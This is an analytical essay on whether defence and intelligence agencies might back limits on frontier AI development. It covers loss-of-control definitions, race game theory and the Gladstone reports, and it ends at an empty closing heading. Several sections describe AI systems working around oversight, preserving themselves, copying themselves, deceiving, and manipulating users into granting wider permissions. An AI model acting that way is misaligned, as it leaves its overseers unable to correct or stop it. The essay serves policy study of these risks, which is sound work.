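# Whether national security institutions could come to favor restraint on frontier AI

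## What it would mean for security institutions to favor restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do most of that work. Governments, especially their defense and intelligence agencies, tend to see frontier AI as a source of strength and want more of it sooner. These agencies are also responsible for identifying threats to the state, and some researchers now count AI that escapes human control among those threats. If the agencies came to agree, they might support limits on what anyone, including their own side, may build.

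### The institutions and their weight

The term "national security institutions" covers armed forces, defense ministries, intelligence agencies, and the councils and legislative committees that direct them. In the United States, these include the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own; the National Security Council in the White House; and the armed services and intelligence committees of Congress. The term excludes civilian regulators, research institutes and campaign groups.

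Civilian advocates of limits on AI do not control large budgets and cannot see or order secret work. A head of government can ignore their open letters with few consequences, but an intelligence chief's warning about a danger to the country is harder to dismiss.

President Trump rejects AI regulation, but in June 2026 he signed an order that lets an intelligence agency examine new models before their public release. The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the NSA will test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which of them count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Companies that choose to take part will give the government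 access 30 days before the public. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days and that the signing slipped by two weeks amid industry complaints of overregulation.

A security institution shows what it favors through its threat assessments, its budget requests and the advice its chiefs give to political leaders. These may differ from what its officers privately believe.

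### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. A chatbot giving wrong answers or a drone veering off course is not loss of control if the operators can switch the system off, find the fault and repair it.

Published definitions of loss of control share this core but differ in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more loosely as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes nothing about whether they might regain that ability. Stix, Hallensleben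 and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, concluded that no agreed definition exists and instead sorted cases into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at an economic threshold that US security agencies already use to identify national-level events, so those agencies' own standard would make anything worse than a deviation their responsibility.

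Loss of control could happen in more than one way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a passive route, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. On the active route, the system works around human oversight. The usual reason for expecting this is that a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, gathers resources and avoids interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed one will tend to do these things even without malice or instructions to do so. People could also deliberately let a highly autonomous system loose, a possibility that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes.

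The likelihood of losing control of AI systems remains in dispute. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the properties showed some warning signs, but often in artificial settings that may not carry over to real use. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and far more capable ones have appeared since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control, and reported wide disagreement among experts. This literature does not offer proof, but it may be enough for officials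 who plan against threats that are merely possible, as military planners normally do.

The phrase "loss of control" has older meanings in defense documents. Stix and colleagues found military texts using it for an adversary's seizure of a nuclear weapon, stolen information and near-accidents in air combat.

### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Some writers hold that only such an AI could escape human control. Others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hold that any sufficiently capable AI could.

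Trump gave the word "superintelligence" a second meaning on September 29, 2026, when he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term applies to exactly the systems that the existing legal definition of AI covers, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. That definition covers a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which is broad enough to include a program that forecasts demand for spare parts. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language defining the new one.

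The Pentagon followed in November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone. The office's programs include the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence. In the announcement, which Newsroom America reprinted as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority". If "superintelligence" had its older meaning of machines that outthink humanity, this would be a public bid to build such machines and win wars with them.

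The opposite confusion is also possible. On December 4, 2026, Trump said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "a little bit" of care was in order. It is unclear from the remark, as Giella reports it, whether he meant today's AI or the hypothetical kind. Some federal web pages use both vocabularies. An American official's reference to super intelligence is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the official wants or fears superintelligence.

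### Limits on use, access and development

Officials who call for guardrails on AI can mean different things. Limits on use restrict what an existing AI system may do, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on access restrict who may obtain AI models, chips or findings, such as export controls that keep advanced chips from a rival. Limits on development restrict what anyone may build or train. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a limit around the start of December 2026, when he called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

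As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, a "red line" can mean either a capability that no system should have or a type of use that no one should permit. A general who endorses red lines may therefore support limits on what AI systems can do, or only on how they are used.

Only limits on development address loss of control at its source. A limit on use works through people: the operator follows the rule, and the machine follows the operator. Loss of control means that the machine no longer follows the operator, and a rule addressed to the operator then achieves nothing. A limit on access keeps a system out of the wrong hands, but an AI system can also escape from the right ones, including those of a well-guarded laboratory that has shown it to nobody. A limit on development applies before the dangerous system exists. (It has a gap of its own, since it does nothing about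 systems that companies have already built.)

Stix and colleagues have more confidence in limits on use than this reasoning suggests. Because researchers do not yet understand well which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, they advise policymakers to focus on where an AI system is deployed, which tools it can use, and which actions it is permitted to take. An AI system that summarizes intelligence reports, for instance, has no need to send messages outside the building. This is sensible advice for present systems, and following it would sacrifice far less than a pause. But Stix and colleagues do not expect it to solve the problem. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI into more sensitive work with wider permissions, and they warn that very advanced systems might manipulate users into granting still more. At that point the precautions would have to hold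 indefinitely. Limits on use can lower the odds of loss of control, perhaps by a lot, but they leave in place a system that grows steadily more dangerous.

Restraint here means supporting limits on AI development. An agency that keeps chips from China while urging American companies to go faster is not practicing restraint, and neither is an army that requires a human decision before every shot but sets no limits on the AI it wants to buy.

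### Why security thinking usually means speed

People usually expect a government that starts to treat AI as a security matter to hurry. This is partly because of the security dilemma, in which a state arms for its own safety, its rivals feel less safe and arm in turn, and all of them end up worse off. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. The review describes a model of such a race in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model also indicates particular dangers when the competitors are closely matched.

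Domestic politics also discourages restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every proposed rule becomes a question of national survival. Companies have used this argument too. Amazon told the US government in 2025 that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" serve national security best.

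Recent American policy fits this pattern. In November 2025 Trump ordered the launch of the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance". A month later, his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tied AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy pressed for faster adoption. In June 2026 the administration issued a directive on AI in the national security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the directive holds commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use the technology, but it also includes the heading "Driving American AI Dominance".

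All this is good evidence of what political leaders currently want, but weaker evidence of what security institutions would advise if they came to see the threat differently. The argument for speed rests on the assumption that the main danger is a rival developing advanced AI first. Executive Order 14409 is already based partly on a different idea, that advanced AI capabilities themselves "introduce new national security considerations." The NSA's 2026 request that AI companies pause their cryptography research shows that an agency can ask for less AI research in at least one field.

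### Four conditions

For a security institution to move from speed to restraint, four things would have to hold:

1. Its leaders believe that loss of control is a real danger.
2. They count that danger as part of the institution's own mission.
3. They expect rivals to accept the same limits.
4. They have a measure that the institution can actually carry out.

Believing that frontier AI is dangerous does little by itself to make a security institution favor restraint. An admiral may privately rate the danger high and still regard it as a matter for regulators or the companies that build the systems. An institution may also take up AI risk but have a different risk in mind. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reads Executive Order 14409 as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, which have both peaceful and hostile uses. The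 natural worry about such a tool is who will use it, and an agency can work hard on that problem for years without asking whether the tool will stay under anyone's control.

The condition about rivals is probably the hardest to meet. Few defense officials could recommend holding back while an enemy carries on, because that would give the enemy the lead. Officials who were certain that a system would escape its builder's control would have no reason to build it, whatever the enemy did, but almost nobody is certain. Without that certainty, the institution has to weigh the risk of its own system escaping against the risk of facing a rival's system that did not, and the answer depends heavily on whether the rival will stop as well.

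A workable measure is one that an institution can carry out with the instruments it has, such as advice, budgets, secrecy, inspection and force. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA examine a model some weeks before its public release if the company volunteers it. The order does not set up a licensing system, so it gives the agency no power to forbid the release or the training before it. A security institution could therefore meet the other three conditions and still be able only to report its fears.

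## The argument that a race to superintelligence endangers the state that runs it

The usual case for racing to superintelligence rests on national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that whoever had superintelligence would completely dominate whoever did not. If that is right, the United States cannot let China build it first, and the obvious way to prevent that is to win the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this case but argue that if superintelligence is worth racing for, the race threatens the survival of any state that enters it. The argument does not depend on concern for humanity at large, so a defense ministry could accept it on national security grounds alone.

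Katzke and Futerman argue from two assumptions, neither of which they claim is true. The first is that superintelligence gives its first developer such a decisive military advantage that rivals cannot resist, and even a nuclear-armed rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and put their own survival first. Someone who rejects these assumptions can reject the argument too, but then has much less reason to race.

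### Three barriers to winning

To win the race, a state would have to avoid war with its rivals, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

War becomes likely because a rival that understands the stakes will see the project as a threat to its existence. It then has reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. The rival may not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The project may stay secret, but its size and electricity use make that unlikely. Or the rival may think it can still win, which requires a close race. Espionage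 makes matters worse, because rivals that can steal the work will erase the lead, and those that cannot will have more reason to strike.

Even if the state avoids war, it will have a system that can defeat the armed forces of any great power, including its own. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligent systems would be "able to overpower countries' national security institutions", so no country has an interest in anyone building one, itself included. Miotti reports that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This is evidence of what such a system can do, but it does not show whether the system would act against its operators' wishes. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger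 argument because it relies only on what advocates of racing already believe. Those advocates can still answer that the developers will keep the system under control, but they cannot also count on the armed forces and intelligence agencies to stop it if the developers fail.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it does not, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. Such an advantage requires a leap in capability so fast that rivals with slightly older AI cannot keep up, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Methods that worked on weaker systems may also fail on far stronger ones. Racing adds to the danger by moving money and researchers from control to capability.

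Even a superintelligence that obeys orders could endanger the state. Whoever commands it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state would have over foreigners, and could stage a coup far more easily. A race meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end it at home. Of the three barriers, this one will probably worry a security institution least, because an agency that expects to run the project is likely to trust itself with the power.

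### A trust dilemma

These dangers make a race bad for everyone, but states might race anyway. Many people describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In that game, each side would break an agreement to hold back even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

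Katzke and Futerman instead call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Because of the three barriers, a state that races alone risks war, loss of control and upheaval at home to build superintelligence when no rival was about to build it. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it. A race is also stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

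An example shows how this works. The numbers are purely illustrative. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state, winning is worth +10, losing to the rival −30, and loss of control −100 to both. If one state races alone, it will get there first, with a 10 percent chance of loss of control. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the chance of loss of control is 15 percent. The expected values are:

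- racing alone: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- holding back while the rival races: 0.9 × (−30) − 0.1 × 100 = −37
- racing against a racing rival: 0.85 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30) − 0.15 × 100 = −23.5

| Illustrative value to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −37 |
| State races | −1 | −23.5 |

A state does better by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1) and racing if the rival races (−23.5 rather than −37). Two such states could end up in a race that each values at −23.5 when both could have had 0.

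A state gains from racing alone if the risk of losing control with a single racer is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If a rival is already racing and that risk is 10 percent, the state would stay out only if joining raised it above 30 percent. The state could therefore still join even if it believed that doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe by half, from 10 to 15 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay, derives the general rule that gives the 9 percent threshold. The threshold equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the loss from catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. When catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and when it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay answers the commentator Hunter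 Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash pointed out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser of a race has nothing left to retaliate with. The essay replies that the formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race.

That reply is correct, but it leaves out how much trust the dilemma requires. With the illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is at least 93 percent sure that its rival will too, because it loses far more by holding back while its rival secretly races than by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They write that the means of checking on a rival could be "far from perfect", since mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their example of a trust dilemma,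 cooperation is worth 10 to each side, and a player who defects alone gets only 2. With those numbers, 11 percent confidence would be enough. The threshold depends on how much a state loses by racing alone, and the smaller that loss, the surer the state must be that its rival will hold back.

### How the risk estimate changes the game

Both the type of game and the trust it requires depend on the estimated risk of loss of control. One agency might accept every payoff in the example but put the risk at 2 percent with one racer and 3 percent with two. Racing alone would then be worth +7.8, and the agency would face a true prisoner's dilemma. Another agency might accept the same payoffs but put the risks at 20 and 25 percent. It would face a trust dilemma, and would need to be only about 49 percent sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. The two agencies would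 give their governments opposite advice about a treaty only because they disagree about a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

More formal models support this argument. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, models two countries that can each develop advanced AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Acceleration improves a country's chance of being first but harms both countries if it produces a risky system. If the expected gain from the better chance of being first is larger than the expected harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which mutual caution is stable. For example, if acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is less than 30 percent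 of the difference in value between coming first and coming second.

Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical, whereas Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one of them to lead. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a state wins by racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, mutual restraint is stable in their model once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would hold back against a racing rival only if loss of control were about 8.9 times as bad. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both figures. When one state has a clear lead, it may find it rational to pause while the state behind sees its chance and races on. An American official who expects China to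 keep racing if the United States pauses is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states have begun to see loss of control as more damaging, and cite public letters, opinion polls, an international summit and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Little of this evidence comes from armed forces or intelligence agencies, whose officials' estimates of the damage are the ones that matter here.

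### Whether states are informed and rational

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for as long as it remains theoretical. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This weakens the first of the three barriers, although they add that a state might risk war if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

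*The Manhattan Trap* answers that a state which does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to race for it. This does not cover a half-informed state, which believes that superintelligence would bring military advantage but not that it would be dangerous. Such a state has a strong reason to race, and it may already exist. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration, in its pursuit of AI dominance, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a half-informed state is making a mistake, since a system that can defeat every army is very dangerous if it escapes. But this shows only how bad an escape would be, so an official who thinks one very unlikely can accept the point and still favor racing.

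Restraint also requires both sides to be informed about the risk. With the illustrative payoffs, a rival that puts the risk from a single racer at 5 percent expects to gain 4.5 by racing alone. A more worried state that knows this should race as well, so one confident government is enough to start a race that the other wanted to avoid.

As for rationality, Roussel and colleagues concede that a state is not a single player. A party facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country over twenty years. This is a serious objection to *The Manhattan Trap* as a forecast but a weaker one to it as advice, because part of a security institution's job is to tell elected leaders about dangers that will outlast their terms.

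### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some advocates of racing accept that loss of control is a danger and give it as a reason to go faster. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate rules for everyone else from a position of strength. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes another argument for racing, which is that researchers learn how to control advanced AI mainly by working on it, and that the systems themselves may be able to help.

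A healthy lead would be hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival refrains from attacking only if it still thinks it can win the race, so in a race without war, nobody has time to spare. Theft could also close the gap. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States finish first, and then either to accept American terms or to be overthrown with tolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety.

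A race also hampers safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before the next ones replace them. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use to a developer that would lose the race by stopping. A large, secure lead might still make a state safer if its government were willing to use it to slow down for safety, but a race makes both the lead and that willingness harder to achieve.

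Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether coming first would bring dominance, since a state slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. In their revised payoffs, a state gains no more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. This strengthens the case for restraint but weakens *The Manhattan Trap*, whose claims about war and loss of control rest on the assumption that the winner takes everything.

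### Whether loss of control is worse than defeat

In the worked example, loss of control is more than three times as bad as losing to the rival. A security institution may weigh them differently. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that considers the two equally bad. It sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either disaster or Chinese dominance. If only the state's survival counts, it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent, which again means being more than 90 percent confident that China would not build.

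States have made choices like this before. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, recall that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "1 in 3 to even". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials will revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind. Compton was a scientist, though, and his remark shows only that it is possible to rank the two dangers the other way.

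An official who fears defeat above all can still prefer mutual restraint. If we set defeat in the example at −100, as bad as loss of control, racing alone is still worth −1, so restraint remains the best reply to restraint. But the state must now be 98 percent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 93 percent, and if the rival is certain to race, the state would race too unless doing so were certain to end in disaster. An institution with these priorities could support a treaty but abandon it at the first credible report of cheating.

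Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider this case unrealistic because no rival is bound to race, and a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could bring one about. An intelligence agency will want better evidence than a lack of public signs, particularly if it needs to be more than 90 percent sure.

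An institution can also accept that racing is dangerous without coming to favor restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Armed forces could adopt this policy immediately, since it needs no agreement with China and involves work they already do. It is a reasonable response to a rival's AI, but much less useful against a system that could overpower the armed forces themselves.

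## Government-commissioned reports that compare advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction

Officials may find arguments about racing and loss of control easier to accept in terms they already use. Governments class nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and have bureaus, treaties and budgets for dealing with them. In 2022 the US State Department paid for a study that compared advanced AI to WMD.

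### The State Department's contract

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI, began warning American officials about the technology in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of them agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year, Gladstone found officials willing to listen at the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the part of the State Department that deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the Bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

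Gladstone delivered the 247-page report *Defense in Depth* (2024) in February 2024 and released it in March. For the report, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall spent thirteen months consulting more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told GZERO in *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone also held workshops where WMD experts from across the US government looked for weaknesses in its analysis and recommendations.

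The first page of Gladstone's report has a disclaimer that the contents "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. The department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or whether the Bureau had added AI to its list. The contract therefore shows that one bureau took the question seriously, but not that it agreed with Gladstone's conclusions.

### What "WMD-like" means

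Harris and colleagues warn of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks, including human extinction. An AI system is WMD-enabling if it helps someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, for instance by designing a pathogen. It poses a WMD-like risk if the system itself could do harm on that scale. Neither term means that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, but the press soon dropped this distinction. For example, Claims Journal ran *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) under a headline that said AI was creating "New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction".

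The action plan addresses two risks. The first is weaponization, which covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks and new uses of robot swarms. The second is loss of control of a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Harris and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies worsens both risks by rewarding speed over safety, and that the spread of the technology multiplies them.

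Weaponization fits the Bureau's existing work much better than loss of control does, because it involves an enemy with a weapon. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that almost everyone in national security can imagine only specific, tangible scenarios, and that many can imagine only those with a foreign human enemy. He thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere, but that the tangible scenarios alone would justify many of the right measures. If this one commentator's impression of the profession is accurate, a security institution could fully adopt the WMD comparison and still overlook loss of control.

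### Licenses and a ban on the largest training runs

The plan has five parts. The government would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on AI chips, and set up an AI Observatory to follow developments. It would also train officials, draw up contingency plans, and fund AI safety research. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty and an international agency to verify compliance.

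The regulator would use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its danger. Companies would need permission to train or deploy a model above one threshold, and training one above a higher threshold would be illegal. The regulator could raise the higher threshold as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

Harris and colleagues set the thresholds using an idea from nuclear nonproliferation, where "breakout time" is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI breakout timeline is how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. The regulator decides how much warning it wants and works backward to the thresholds. Harris and colleagues give the example of an 18-month timeline to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Mowshowitz cites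 an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Very roughly a thousand of the best chips of early 2024 could do this, running at a little under half their rated speed. To guarantee 18 months' warning, the regulator would have to know about any group with more computing power than that.

Mowshowitz describes the example regime as a set of tiers, the lowest of which is largely free of restrictions:

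| Example tier | Training computation (operations) | Treatment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The developer tests the model on MMLU, a broad exam for language models; a score of 70 percent moves it to tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | A leak of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as irreversible and a possible national security risk |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now, because of loss of control |

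The top tier, taken literally, would have forbidden GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Edouard Harris replied under Mowshowitz's post that the figures were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", since any fixed number would soon be out of date. But Gladstone did recommend a ban, and left the regulator to set the threshold.

TIME reports that Gladstone also wanted the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw releasing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail terms, and to explore blocking research that makes training more efficient. The plan's emergency powers would allow a general moratorium on AI development. These measures would apply to American companies first, so the plan counts as restraint.

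Mowshowitz supports the structure of Gladstone's proposal but not its numbers. He thinks the lowest realistic threshold for a ban was 10²⁷ operations, and that Gladstone's example figures would have driven AI development abroad, though mostly to friendly countries. He also finds the evidence too weak to persuade an informed skeptic. Gladstone consulted some 200 people and quotes a few alarmed employees of AI companies, without reporting how many of the others agreed. Its case for loss of control relies on theory, because direct evidence was scarce in early 2024. These criticisms are fair, and a security institution would need to know whether the alarmed employees were typical before it asked for a ban.

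### What happened to the proposals

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME in 2024 that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without an outside shock. Congress has so far neither enacted the ban nor created the licensing agency, and companies have trained models far larger than GPT-4.

Policy on open models has gone the opposite way. Donald Trump revoked several of President Biden's AI directives in January 2025 and issued an AI Action Plan that July (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). The plan encourages companies to publish model weights and calls for "open models founded on American values" (CSET, *Trump's Plan for AI*). Biden also proposed worldwide export controls on AI chips in January 2025, but Trump rescinded them and, according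 to CNAS (2025), has put more effort into promoting American AI overseas than into restricting it.

The idea of an AI Observatory has fared better. Its nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests the most advanced American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Gladstone deserves little credit for it, since the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has remained interested in testing for national security risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Bullock welcomes the plan's acknowledgment that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks.

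Something like Allen's outside shock, in this case over weaponization, came in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved very good at hacking. A forum post, *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, summarizes a New York Times story that named Mythos as the immediate reason the White House was considering vetting models before release. Executive Order 14409 followed in June. It provided for voluntary examination by the NSA but set no limit on development.

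States have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get a license to train models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one frontier developer's proposal to write these laws into federal law, override the state versions, and strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center. The center would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. These measurements would be directly relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, but so far only a company has proposed them.

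### A plan to build it safely

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris, is a plan for the United States to build superintelligence itself. It was published a year after *Defense in Depth*, which the brothers wrote with Mark Beall. By then Beall had left to start a political fund that campaigned for AI safety laws. The 2025 report's title page names no government client, and the public copy has long redactions. The brothers spent twelve months on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers.

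Harris and Harris were at least as worried as before. They expect people to see superintelligence increasingly as a source of WMD capabilities, "if not as a WMD in and of itself". They write that in private conversations, AI safety researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 percent, and rarely lower. These estimates come from talks with 12 current or former researchers at the leading companies, so they are weak evidence about the true risk, but they show what Harris and Harris believed when they recommended preparing for a project.

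Harris and Harris are mainly concerned with security. They think Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, in which case faster American progress may help China first. During a visit to a data center, a former special forces operator described an attack costing under $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for six months or more. They therefore want the United States to delay China's progress, secure its own laboratories, and only then push toward superintelligence. A partnership of government and industry, probably under the Department of Energy, would do this work and run offensive operations against rivals from the start.

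The project's leaders for strategy, security and control would all have to approve dangerous training runs. The project would need to be able to halt development after a serious breach, if the technical evidence showed that control would be too hard, or if oversight began to fail. Until its researchers had confidence in their methods of control, it would build only the narrowest tools that could give the United States a lasting advantage. Harris and Harris also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because it might give the country "the choice not to build superintelligence at all". This restraint is conditional, and it depends on leaders being willing to stop when the evidence is ambiguous and a rival may be close behind. Harris and Harris expect leaders in that position to be tempted by superficial fixes.

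### What two official bodies concluded

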